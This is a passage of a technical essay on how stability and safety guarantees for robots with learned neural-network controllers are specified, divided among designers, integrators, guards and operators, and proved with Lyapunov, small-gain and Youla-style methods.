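# Responsibility for stability in robots that learn: what designers, learned policies and safety guards can each guarantee

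## What stability means and who can promise it

A robot is stable if it returns to its intended motion after a disturbance, such as a shove, a wet floor or a heavier box. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the mathematics of this property in 1892, and for a long time control engineers could apply it directly because a person had written every equation in the controller. In many walking robots, a neural network now does part of the controller's work. Training sets the network's parameters by trial and error in a simulator, and nobody can tell from those parameters how the robot will respond to a new kind of push. These robots often walk better than the ones they replaced, but it is harder to say what grounds there are for expecting them to stay upright and who is responsible for ensuring that they do.

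Engineers can approach stability in four ways. They can build a guarantee into the structure of the controller, so that it holds whatever the network learns. They can try to prove that the finished network is stable, or test whether it is. They can add a guard, a separate component that checks the network's actions while the robot runs and overrides the bad ones. Or they can do without a guarantee and plan to retrain the network after each failure. Many robots combine several of these approaches, so each team can easily assume that another team is handling stability.

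### A humanoid and its closed loop

The Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom (roughly, 29 motor-driven joints), shows most of the parts. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, had it follow reference motions such as a forward reach. A learned policy, here a neural network, takes in the reference and the robot's state and outputs a target angle for every joint. The network got its parameters from reinforcement learning, a procedure that adjusts a policy over many trials so that it collects more of a numerical reward. A low-level motor controller then converts the targets into torques. The usual choice is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

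$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ and $\dot q$ are the measured joint angles and speeds. The gain $K_p$ acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and $K_d$ acts like a damper. A guard sits between the policy and the motors. It computes the torque that the policy's targets would produce, alters that torque if the motion would bring, say, a hand too close to an obstacle, and converts the result back into joint targets. A human operator can stop the robot.

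The measurements come from ordinary sensors. On the four-legged robot in *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal, 2026), encoders measure the joints and an inertial measurement unit senses which way gravity points. *FAITH* (2026), another project with a G1, adds a laser scanner that runs ten scans a second. Its learned controller sets new joint targets 50 times a second, and its PD controller updates the torques 1,000 times a second, so the motors get twenty torque updates for each output of the learned controller.

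The torques move the robot, the sensors measure the movement, and the measurements go back into the policy. Stability is a property of this whole closed loop. A policy that keeps a robot upright can topple it after someone raises the motor gains, because the same joint target now produces a different torque. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) worked with a larger Unitree humanoid, the H1, and concluded in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* that engineers cannot treat a policy and its PD controller independently. Pal and colleagues prepared for this problem by varying the gains during training, $K_p$ between 0.8 and 1.3 times its nominal value and $K_d$ between 0.5 and 1.5 times.

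Guards cause the same trouble. In one of the G1 experiments, the reference motion led the hand into a ball that the guard was supposed to keep it away from. When the guard held the hand back, the policy kept reaching to correct the tracking error, and the robot oscillated violently. The operator had to stop five of ten trials. Mohnot and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with the guard running and gave it information about the constraints, after which the robot completed all ten trials. Ten trials on one robot is a small sample, but the mechanism is clear enough.

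Another part, the retraining pipeline, lies outside the robot. A developer uses it to collect failures, update the policy and send it out again. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes one for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. An internal fleet runs for more than 2,000 robot-hours a week and uploads its logs. Engineers reproduce the falls in simulation where they can, add them to the training or evaluation scenarios, retrain the policy, test it again, and ship it to customers as a software update.

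### Stability, and how a shrinking number proves it

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, write the closed loop as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k)$$

The state $x_k$ collects everything that matters about the robot at time step $k$, such as joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the torso. The action $u_k$ comes from the policy $\pi$, and $w_k$ is the disturbance. An equilibrium $\bar x$ is a state in which the undisturbed robot remains, for instance standing upright. (For a walking robot one measures the deviation from a reference gait instead.)

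The equilibrium is *stable* if small deviations stay small. Formally, there is a radius $r > 0$ and a function $\gamma$, which is zero at zero and increases continuously from there, such that every start within distance $r$ of $\bar x$ satisfies

$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \gamma(\|x_0 - \bar x\|) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0$$

It is *asymptotically stable* if the deviations also die out. The bound then becomes $\beta(\|x_0 - \bar x\|, k)$, where $\beta$ grows with the initial deviation and shrinks to zero as $k$ increases. This bound may hold only for initial deviations within a certain radius. For example, a robot can be asymptotically stable for every nudge that tilts it by less than ten degrees and still fall over at eleven. A data sheet that only calls the robot "stable" omits this limit.

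Checking these definitions directly would mean following every possible trajectory for ever. Lyapunov's method replaces that with a check on single steps. One looks for a function $V$ that behaves like energy: zero at the equilibrium, larger further away, and between two increasing functions of the distance, $\alpha_1(\|x-\bar x\|) \le V(x) \le \alpha_2(\|x-\bar x\|)$. If $V$ never increases from one step to the next, then

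$$\alpha_1(\|x_k - \bar x\|) \le V(x_k) \le V(x_0) \le \alpha_2(\|x_0 - \bar x\|)$$

and so the deviation can never exceed $\alpha_1^{-1}(\alpha_2(\|x_0 - \bar x\|))$. That is the definition of stability, provided the robot starts close enough to $\bar x$ never to leave the region where the condition on $V$ holds.

Asymptotic stability requires $V$ to decrease by at least $\alpha_3(\|x_k - \bar x\|)$ at each step, where $\alpha_3$ is again zero at zero and increasing. If the state stayed at least $\varepsilon > 0$ away from $\bar x$, $V$ would fall by at least $\alpha_3(\varepsilon)$ every step. Since $V$ cannot drop below zero, the state must come within $\varepsilon$ of $\bar x$ after finitely many steps. The earlier bound then keeps it nearby. Because $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, the deviation converges to zero.

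Both definitions assume that the world pushes once and then leaves the robot alone. Under continuing disturbances the useful notion is *input-to-state stability*:

$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar x\|, k) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{0 \le j < k} \|w_j\|\Big)$$

The first term is the fading memory of where the robot started. The second is a lasting error whose bound grows with the largest disturbance. The proof again uses a function $V$, which may now rise a little when the disturbance is large:

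$$V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k) + \sigma(\|w_k\|) - \alpha_3(\|x_k - \bar x\|)$$

with $\sigma$ another increasing function that is zero at zero.

As a one-dimensional example, let $e_k$ be the forward lean of the torso in degrees. Suppose the controller removes a fifth of the lean at each step and disturbances add $w_k$, so that $e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + w_k$. With $V = |e|$, the change in $V$ is at most $-0.2\,|e_k| + |w_k|$, which has the required form. Adding up the steps gives $|e_k| \le 0.8^k |e_0| + 5 \sup |w_j|$. Under a steady push that adds 0.2 degrees per step, the lean settles at one degree and stays there until the push ends.

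Input-to-state stability is also useful for robots that learn. Schoellig and colleagues count a learned model's error as part of $w$, along with pushes and gusts, so an engineer who can bound that error can also bound how far the robot will stray.

### Staying within limits is a different property

In control engineering, a robot is safe if its state never leaves a set of permitted states, such as those in which its joints are within their range and its hands are away from the ball. A robot in a permitted state may still be unsafe, because it could be moving towards a wall too fast to stop. Engineers therefore use the concept of *forward invariance*. A set $S$ is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in $S$ remains in $S$ at all later times. A robot is safe if it starts in a forward invariant set that lies entirely inside the permitted states.

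None of this requires the robot to settle. Suppose the controller in the example instead overcorrects, turning each lean into one 1.2 times as large on the other side, and a guard stops the lean at 5 degrees. A lean of 0.1 degrees reaches the limit at step 22, less than half a second at 50 steps a second, and the robot then rocks between plus and minus 5 degrees forever. The guard keeps every lean within the limit, so the leans of up to 5 degrees form a forward-invariant set. But the upright posture is unstable, because any lean, however small, grows into the same 5-degree rocking.

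The guards that engineers use can keep a system safe without keeping it stable. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives a three-dimensional example in which a guard keeps the state out of a forbidden ball, but the closed loop has a limit cycle, an orbit that the state can follow forever. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024) starts from the observation that a guard may not preserve the original controller's asymptotic stability.

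A fall can also be safe. In *FAITH*, the G1 robot recovers its balance after a light push while avoiding a group of boxes, and the same controller can make it fall away from them. Falling away protects the boxes even though the robot does not stay upright.

A stable equilibrium also does not make every permitted state a safe starting point. A robot may start within its limits, leave them and hit someone before returning to rest. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable *set* is necessarily forward invariant, but this applies only if the whole permitted set is asymptotically stable, and a stable equilibrium inside it does not guarantee that. A Lyapunov function can help. Because $V$ never rises, the states with $V(x) \le c$ form a forward-invariant set, as long as they all lie where the decrease condition holds. If the engineer can choose $c$ so that these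 states also lie within the limits, the same function can be used to prove both stability and safety for starts in that set.

Researchers use the terms "stability" and "safety" in different ways. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists stability guarantees as one kind of safety constraint. Separating the two terms is more useful for assigning responsibility, because a supplier can deliver one property without the other.

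### Why learning raised the question

Some kinds of learning do not threaten stability. Schoellig and colleagues set out what prior knowledge each family of learning methods requires and what it can guarantee. Several of these families rely on model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, applies the first action of the plan and then plans again.

| Method family | What the designer supplies | Closed-loop guarantee |
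|---|---|---|
| Linear regression for a dynamics model | linear structure or known basis functions | robust stability; robust or probabilistic constraint satisfaction |
| Neural network as dynamics model | architecture, optionally physical structure | stability, through bounds on how sharply the network responds; input-to-state stability of recurrent models |
| Bayesian linear regression | basis functions, prior, noise model | probabilistic constraint satisfaction or worst-case bounds; overconfident if the basis is wrong |
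| Gaussian processes (a probability distribution over possible dynamics) | prior mean, covariance kernel, noise model | probabilistic constraint satisfaction; stability through invariant terminal sets; worst-case safety |
| Feedback gain computed directly from data | a linear system, or known basis functions | (robust) stability, with a computable region where it holds |
| Predictive control directly from data | a long enough horizon, suitable tuning | stability and robustness; constraint satisfaction |
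| Model-free reinforcement learning | a reward, and a definition of states and actions | none intrinsic |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | the same, optionally some model structure | safety through Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, safety filters or soft constraints |
| Imitation of an expert or of a predictive controller | the expert | constraint satisfaction, through robustness margins or projection |
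| Bayesian optimisation of a few controller settings | the controller structure | whatever that structure already guarantees |

Schoellig and colleagues offer the entries as representative examples, not a complete list, but the guarantees in them clearly come from what the designer already knew. Model-free reinforcement learning, which never builds a model of the robot's dynamics, requires the least prior knowledge and has no guarantee of its own. Engineers use it to train many of today's walking policies. The word "intrinsic" still leaves room for a guarantee from elsewhere, and the row for model-based reinforcement learning includes some such additions.

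The reason is that the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k, u_k)$, where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one (unrelated to the function $\gamma$ above), makes later rewards count for less. This is an average over the trials that the simulator generates, so a policy that falls in one rare situation can still have a very high average. Designers do include balance in the reward. Pal and colleagues penalise errors in body height with a weight of 30 and errors in body orientation with a weight of 5, against a weight of 1 for following the commanded velocity. Such penalties discourage falling but don't rule it out. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that training merely encourages. Reward penalties are of the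 last kind.

Training a policy first and looking for a Lyapunov function afterwards is impractical without a model of the robot's dynamics. The condition on $V$ has to hold at every state in a region, and checking it requires knowing where each state leads. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) points out that without a model, this would mean trying all possible pairs of consecutive states. A G1 has 29 joint angles and 29 joint speeds, so even a coarse grid of ten values for each gives $10^{58}$ states.

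The evidence that learned walkers are stable is mostly experimental. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) tests a four-legged Unitree Go1 with increasingly hard kicks and checks whether its body returns to its normal height. Boston Dynamics counts falls. Its earlier controller for Spot, which used predictive control and no learned policy, averaged hundreds of hours between falls. The company reports that Spot now falls less often but gives no new figure. These results are evidence of stability, and they may persuade a buyer more than a theorem about a simplified model would, but they cover only the kicks and floors that somebody tried.

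### Who carries the guarantee and who answers for it

Several people shape the closed loop before a robot reaches a customer. The *designer of the control structure* decides what the network can influence. On Spot, the learned policy shares the walking with a model-based controller, while on the G1 the policy sets every joint target. Those who *train the policy* choose the simulator, the reward and the range of conditions. Pal and colleagues trained only on flat ground with up to 3 kg of extra mass, so their training didn't cover a stony slope or a 5 kg load. The *supplier of the guard* states which limits the guard enforces and under what assumptions.

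The *integrator* puts the parts together and is often the first to see the complete loop. Mohnot and colleagues acted as integrators when they joined two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, to an existing guard design on a Unitree robot. Neither policy had been trained with a guard. The oscillations came from the combination, so testing the policy and the guard separately could have missed them. Finally, the *operator* chooses the floor, the load and the task, and can press the stop button. One company may fill several of these roles. Boston Dynamics designs Spot's controller, trains the policy and ships the updates, while its customers decide where the robot walks.

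A component *carries* a guarantee when the property follows from how the component works, given stated assumptions. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formulation of the problem. For example, the guard that Muraccioli and colleagues built keeps the H1's joint speeds within or close to their limits if its optimisation problem has a solution at every step and the modelling error stays below a known bound. The person or organisation that *answers for* the guarantee must find out whether that bound holds for a particular robot with a worn gearbox and a new payload, and must take the robot out of service if it does not. Standards and the law may add to this duty. Neither a guard nor a policy can answer for a guarantee, even if the policy has walked for many hours without falling.

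## Writing the stability claim and dividing it between components

The claim that a robot "is stable" can't be checked as written, because the answer depends on details it leaves out, such as how hard the robot is pushed. A team can make the claim checkable by specifying the property, the starting states, the largest disturbance, the error allowed in the model, how long the claim lasts and what ends it. The team can then divide the claim into parts and give each part an owner.

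### What a checkable claim contains

The verb in a stability claim mostly determines which property the claim describes. "Stays within" describes a forward-invariant set, "returns to" describes asymptotic stability, and "settles to within" describes input-to-state stability and needs a distance after it.

The stability claim applies only to the stated starting states and to disturbances within the stated bound. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of run-time guards, compares such conditions to an operational design domain, the self-driving industry's term for the roads, weather and times of day that a car is meant to handle. Hsu and colleagues also argue, in reply to critics who object that guarantees promise absolute safety, that a guarantee only gives the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. The same is true of a stability guarantee.

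Model error counts as part of the disturbance, but it deserves its own entry because different people can reduce it. *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control* (2026) shows how detailed this entry can be. For machines that repeat the same task, it uses separate allowances for prediction errors over complete runs, the numerical solver, differences between test and real conditions, and declared disturbances to calculate how close to the target the machine finally stays. If the solver's allowance is the largest, better learning will not help much.

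Some entries in the claim cannot be determined from measurements alone. The guarantee in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) holds for a specified set of states with a stated minimum probability. Like all guarantees based on Gaussian processes, it requires a bound on how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics can be. Someone has to supply that bound from prior knowledge, and the claim should name them.

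A probability means little unless the claim also states the period it covers. Hsu and colleagues note that some methods bound the chance of failure over all future time, and others only at each time step. Suppose a supplier promises that a robot stays within its limits with probability 0.999999 at each time step. At 50 time steps a second, there are 180,000 in an hour. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in that hour is about 16 per cent.

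Updating the controller can also invalidate a stability claim. The certificate for repetitive machines applies only to a frozen controller, because its statistics are valid only if runs after deployment resemble the calibration runs. For robots that learn while they work, *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) requires the guarantees to hold throughout learning, not just for one set of parameters.

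### A claim for a one-line robot

Let $x$ be the forward lean of a torso, scaled so that the claim covers leans from −1 to 1. Without control, the lean grows by a fifth at each step. A motor can apply a correction $u$, and disturbances add $w$:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1, \quad |w_k| \le 0.1$$

The designer supplies $u = -0.7x + r$, where $r$ is the output of a learned policy. The closed loop is then

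$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + r_k + w_k$$

The integrator adds a clamp, a line of code that replaces any $r$ outside the range −0.3 to 0.3 with the nearer limit. From any lean within 1, the next lean is at most $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9$, which is still within 1, so the same argument applies to the following step. The motor command is at most $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$, which the motor can deliver. A clamp at 0.4 would still keep the lean within 1, but the command could reach 1.1, and the designer would have to redo the calculation for a motor at its limit.

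Each step halves the old lean and adds at most 0.4. Adding up the steps gives

$$|x_k| \le 0.5^k |x_0| + \frac{0.3+0.1}{1-0.5}\,(1 - 0.5^k) \le 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5^k$$

In the long run, the lean is therefore within 0.8. The worst case approaches 0.8 without reaching it, so a tester needs a claim with a deadline: the lean is within 0.81 from the fifth step on.

The factor 1.2 comes from a measurement and may be wrong. If it is off by at most 0.04, the error adds at most 0.04 per step while the lean is within 1, which leaves 0.06 of the disturbance allowance for pushes. If the team had instead given the whole 0.1 to pushes and the true factor were 1.3, the lean would still stay within 1, because $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. But the long-run bound would rise from 0.8 to $0.4/(1-0.6) = 1$, so that part of the claim would no longer hold.

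The complete claim fits in a paragraph:

> If the lean starts within 1, it stays within 1 at every step and within 0.81 from the fifth step on. This holds whatever the policy outputs, provided that the clamp limits r to 0.3, pushes add at most 0.06 per step, and the factor 1.2 is right to within 0.04. The guarantee lasts as long as the controller runs, unless anyone changes the gain, the clamp, the motor or the permitted load, or the measured disturbance exceeds 0.1.

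The stability claim does not guarantee that the robot returns to upright. A policy that always outputs 0.3 complies with the claim but makes the robot rest at a lean of 0.6. A policy that pushes back with full force, −0.3 for a forward lean and 0.3 for a backward one, also complies but can leave the robot rocking between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

### Contracts between components

Engineers write such divisions as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ that requires a component to behave as $G$ describes if everything around it behaves as $A$ describes. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) presents contracts as a way to "divide responsibilities among the system components". In the example, the designer's feedback assumes a start within 1, $|r| \le 0.3$ and $|w| \le 0.1$, and guarantees the two bounds on the lean. The clamp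 guarantees $|r| \le 0.3$ and assumes nothing about the policy, which has no contract.

Dividing the stability claim between components lets a team replace one component without analysing the whole robot again, as long as the new one satisfies the old contract. In the example, a retrained policy needs no new stability analysis.

The two bounds depend on each other. The model error adds at most 0.04 only because the lean is within 1, and the lean is within 1 only because the model error is small. The argument still holds because the lean at one step limits the error at that step, which limits the lean at the next. Without such a delay, circular guarantees can fail. Saoud and colleagues give an example of a component whose state grows at the square root of its input, $\dot x = \sqrt{w}$, starting from zero. It satisfies the contract "if the input has been zero so far, the output has been zero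 so far". When its output is also its input, the equation becomes $\dot x = \sqrt{x}$, and $x = t^2/4$ is a solution. The state grows although the component never breaks its contract, because the assumption and the guarantee fail at the same instant.

Saoud and colleagues fix this by requiring at least one component in every loop to keep its guarantee slightly longer than its assumption has held. A component that updates its output only at sampling times can do this. For contracts about staying within limits, they also prove that the requirement is unnecessary if nearby states and inputs never produce very different rates of change.

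A second problem with contracts is that a component satisfies its contract whenever the assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned components, measures the probability that a run satisfies "if $A$, then $G$". If the assumption fails in 99 runs out of 100, the contract holds in at least those 99, however badly the component behaves. A supplier who reports a high probability should therefore also report how often the assumption was true.

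### Joining two stable parts

The clamp cannot bring the robot upright, because it allows a large $r$ even when the lean is tiny. Doing so requires a guarantee that the correction shrinks with the lean, say $|r| \le L|x|$ for some number $L$. The small-gain theorem shows how small $L$ has to be. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) states that two stable systems in a feedback loop form a stable whole if the total gain around the loop is strictly less than one.

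In the example, the designer's feedback turns a lasting correction of size $R$ into a lean of at most $R/(1-0.5) = 2R$. The policy turns a lean of size $X$ into a correction of at most $LX$. One trip around the loop multiplies the lean by at most $2L$, so the condition is $L < 0.5$. With $L = 0.3$, each step gives $|x_{k+1}| \le 0.8|x_k| + 0.1$. The lean settles within 0.5 and goes to zero if the disturbances stop.

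With $r = 0.6x$, the loop gain is 1.2, which fails the small-gain test. The designer's feedback is stable and the policy only multiplies its input by a constant, but together they give $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + w_k$, and the upright posture is unstable. The test can also reject a stable loop, because it ignores signs. For example, $r = -0.6x$ fails too, although it gives $x_{k+1} = -0.1x_k + w_k$ and the robot straightens up almost at once.

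Saoud and colleagues use contracts to derive a small-gain result whose bound, $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, has the same form as $0.4/(1-0.5)$ above. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends the idea to properties other than distance from a resting point, such as whether traffic jams on two connected stretches of motorway keep clearing.

Someone has to be responsible for $L$. The people who train the policy can be, if they can bound the network's Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of change in its input) and ensure that its output is zero at zero lean. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the size of the resulting small-gain test depends on the plant model and the width of the network's last layer, but not on the network's depth. *Neural-ESO* (2026) puts the Lipschitz constant into inequalities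 that the designer can satisfy by choosing the feedback gains.

Alternatively, the integrator can take responsibility for the stability claim by adding a clamp that limits the policy's output more tightly as the robot's lean shrinks. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) places such a clamp between the network and a robot arm's joint commands. The clamp blocks the policy's output when the arm is within a chosen distance of its target. The arm's error then shrinks towards that distance whatever the policy outputs, but the policy can't help reduce the error that remains.

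One component can often keep a system within its limits, but settling requires components to work together. In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026) design a two-layer controller on this principle and simulate it on an energy storage system. The lower layer enforces the limits whatever the planner above it commands. Reaching the goal requires guarantees from both layers. The planner must not change its command by more than a stated amount, and the lower layer must settle close to that command before the planner's next update. If the planner finds no solution, it repeats its last command. The system then stays within its limits but may make no further progress towards the goal.

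### A rover that must get home

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, used contracts for a small wheeled rover. In a Simplex architecture, an uncertified advanced controller, which can be learned, normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a certified baseline controller when the state is about to leave a safe region. Phan and colleagues wanted to guarantee that the rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle, although it has no map of the obstacles or the power stations.

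The rover's planner picks destinations, its navigator steers, and an inner loop turns the wheels. The planner guarantees that the battery always holds enough energy to return to the last power station. It assumes that, when it orders a return, the navigator will reach the station using at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the energy of the outward journey. The navigator guarantees this, and also avoids obstacles, assuming that the rover moves and senses as specified. The inner loop guarantees that assumption unconditionally. The proof works upwards from the inner loop, using the rule that if one component guarantees $q$ assuming $p$, and another guarantees $p$ unconditionally, the two together guarantee $q$.

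The planner's contract is enough to calculate when to turn back, without any knowledge of how the navigator works. The rover must return once its battery level $B$ satisfies

$$B \le E_{\text{step}} + E_{\text{turn}} + E_{\text{back}} + (1+\varepsilon)\,E_{\text{out}}$$

Here $E_{\text{step}}$ is the most energy the rover can use before the planner's next decision, $E_{\text{back}}$ is the energy needed to undo that movement, $E_{\text{turn}}$ is the energy needed to turn around, and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the energy used since the last station. On a battery scale of 100, the first three terms add up to 5.588.

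A separate guard on each component would not have been enough, because only the navigator's backtracking controller provides a guarantee about energy; its normal controller does not. The navigator therefore has to switch to backtracking when the planner switches to its baseline, and Phan and colleagues hardwired a signal between the two decision modules to ensure that it does.

In one simulated run, the rover turned back with a battery level of 29.07 and arrived with 0.07. Phan and colleagues had set $\varepsilon$ to zero because the simulation had no sensing or motor errors. A return journey that used one per cent more energy would have drained the battery on the way. The evidence for the inner loop's contract is weaker still, because Phan and colleagues assume that the contract holds instead of proving it, and it includes the condition that the rover can stop instantaneously. A builder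 who copies the proof also has to measure $\varepsilon$ and the braking distance.

Phan and colleagues also treat a property closer to stability: that the rover visits all its targets before a deadline. The deadline matters because a decision module that looks one update ahead cannot detect a violation of a requirement to visit them "eventually". The lean claim includes the deadline "from the fifth step on" for the same reason.

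### The responsibility table

For the one-line robot, the designer is responsible for the gain and the model, and the integrator is responsible for the clamp. The people who train the policy have no responsibility for stability. Someone must also be responsible for each of the remaining assumptions. The monitor in the table uses $\hat w_k = x_{k+1} - 1.2x_k - u_k$, which the robot can calculate after every step.

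| Claim | Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback halves the lean at each step, apart from r and w | The factor 1.2 is right to within 0.04; the sensor reads the lean correctly | Designer | Measurements on this robot, at the lightest and heaviest permitted load | Alarm if ŵ leaves the range −0.1 to 0.1 |
| r stays between −0.3 and 0.3 | The clamp runs at every step, and nothing rescales r after it | Integrator | Test with absurdly large policy outputs | Log of r after the clamp, with the share of steps spent at the limit |
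| The motor delivers any command between −1 and 1 | Battery charge and temperature within the data sheet's range | Integrator | Bench test | Comparison of commanded and measured torque |
| Pushes add at most 0.06 per step | The floor, load and surroundings match the specification | Operator | Site inspection, load limit | The same alarm on ŵ |
| The robot starts within a lean of 1 | Staff follow the start-up procedure | Operator | Written procedure | The controller refuses to start outside this range |
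| The lean stays within 1 and is within 0.81 from the fifth step on | All the rows above | Integrator | The calculation, plus trials with the worst possible r | Alarm if the lean exceeds either bound |
| No stability claim for the policy | None | Policy's trainers | None needed for stability | None needed for stability |

A single alarm on $\hat w$ is not enough to distinguish a shove from a modelling error, although readings that keep growing in proportion to the lean suggest a modelling error. The alarm also comes one step late. If a push of 0.3 arrives at a lean of 1, the next lean can be 1.1, which is outside the range of the claim. If the disturbances in the following step are within the permitted range, the lean returns to at most 0.95 and the claim applies again. After larger pushes, the robot may need a guard with a backup controller.

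Some designs do depend on a guarantee about the learned policy. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network imitates a predictive controller already proved stable, and the proof applies to the network only if its output stays within a prescribed error of the controller's. The last row of the table would then contain that error bound, with a certificate as evidence, and each retraining would require a new certificate.

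### Where divisions of responsibility fail

If nobody monitors an assumption, it can fail unnoticed. If a heavier load raises the factor 1.2, the robot may walk well for weeks before a push that the claim once covered knocks it over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of testing and proof before deployment removes this problem, and recommends run-time monitors with a verified fallback. The learned part's own activity can serve as a simple monitor. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), a bounded correction acts on top of a frozen policy, and persistent correction indicates that the robot no longer matches the conditions that the policy learned. In the example, an $r$ that stays at its clamp for hours is worth investigating for the same reason.

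In other cases, each party believes that the other holds the claim. The policy's trainers may leave out an output limit because they expect the integrator to clamp $r$, while the integrator leaves out the clamp because the network "only outputs small corrections". A steady output of 0.6 then takes the robot to a lean of 1.2. The same mistake is easy to make when a bounded correction is added to a learned base policy. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) keeps a learned policy frozen as the stabilising controller and limits the authority of an added correction. The limit keeps the robot's behaviour near that of the frozen policy, so whoever supplies the correction still depends on someone else to show that the frozen policy is stable.

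Guards can also invalidate another component's assumption. Takayama and colleagues point out that filtering the motor command changes how the robot follows its reference, while the planner's model is based on the unfiltered behaviour. The G1 that oscillated near the ball had a similar problem. Takayama and colleagues' guard avoids the conflict by altering the reference instead of the motor command.

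The most common mistake may be using "safe" to mean "stable". Suppose a purchase order for the one-line robot specifies a controller that "keeps the robot safe", and the supplier demonstrates that the lean never exceeds 1. The supplier has met the order, even if the robot stays at a lean of 0.6 all day. A buyer who wants the robot upright has to specify that the lean return to zero once the disturbances stop, and the supplier will then need either a bound on $L$ or a clamp that tightens near zero.

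## Designing controllers that stay stable whatever is learned

Unlike the clamp, the small-gain condition ensures that the one-line robot returns upright, but it requires the policy to respond weakly to the lean. A designer can avoid this restriction by giving the policy only the part of each measurement that a model did not predict. The policy can then respond strongly, and the robot still straightens up after the disturbances stop. The control theorists Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed this idea for linear systems in the mid-1970s.

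### Reacting only to prediction errors

In the Youla parameterisation, the designer supplies a base controller that already stabilises the robot. The designer also supplies an observer, a model that receives the same commands as the robot and predicts its next measurement. The learned part, $Q$, receives the prediction error and adds its output to the base controller's command. $Q$ may be any system that is itself stable.

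For the one-line robot, the base controller is $u = -0.7x$ and the observer predicts a lean of $1.2x_{k-1} + u_{k-1}$. If the model is exact, the prediction error is the last disturbance, $w_{k-1}$. The policy can't influence this error, because the prediction already accounts for every command. The correction therefore never feeds back into the policy's input, so the policy cannot create an unstable loop.

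Take the simplest learned part, a single number $q$ that multiplies the prediction error. The closed loop is

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + q\,w_{k-1} + w_k$$

With pushes of at most 0.1, the lean settles within $0.1\,(1 + 2\,|0.5+q|)$. The base controller alone ($q = 0$) gives a bound of 0.2. With $q = -0.5$, the correction removes the remainder of each push one step later, and the bound falls to 0.1. With $q = -1$, the bound is 0.2 again, but a steady push no longer leaves any lean. A poor choice such as $q = 3$ allows a lean of 0.8. Which $q$ the robot learns depends on the reward, but in every case the lean returns to zero once the pushes stop.

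For linear systems, this form covers every stabilising controller and no others. For example, after the initial lean has died out, $q = -0.5$ gives the same commands as $u = -1.2x$, a controller that acts on the lean directly. To rewrite a controller in this form, the designer runs it on a simulated copy of the robot that receives the prediction errors, and has $Q$ output the difference between that controller's command and the base controller's. The unstable policy $r = 0.6x$ can also be rewritten this way, but the resulting $Q$ is unstable, so training is not allowed to choose it.

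The guarantee weakens when the model is wrong. If the true factor is 1.24, the prediction error becomes $w_{k-1} + 0.04\,x_{k-1}$. The lean $x_{k-1}$ depends on earlier corrections, so there is now a feedback loop through the policy. A correction of size $R$ causes a lean of at most $R/(1-0.54)$, or about $2.2R$, which adds at most about $0.087R$ to the prediction error. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability for any $|q|$ below 11.5. At $q = 12$ the robot is unstable. A policy that acts on the lean would have to keep its gain below 0.46, so even with this model error the Youla form allows a gain 25 times as large.

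### The Youla-REN

Robots have nonlinear dynamics, and they rarely measure their whole state. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extended the construction to such systems and made $Q$ a neural network. They set two hard requirements and one soft one. Every controller in the class must be stable in closed loop with the robot, and ordinary gradient-based training must be able to search the class without extra constraints. The soft requirement is that the class should exclude as few good controllers as possible.

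Their notion of stability is *contraction*. Two copies of the robot that start in different states and receive the same inputs must converge:

$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le \beta\,\alpha^t\,|x^a_0 - x^b_0|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1$$

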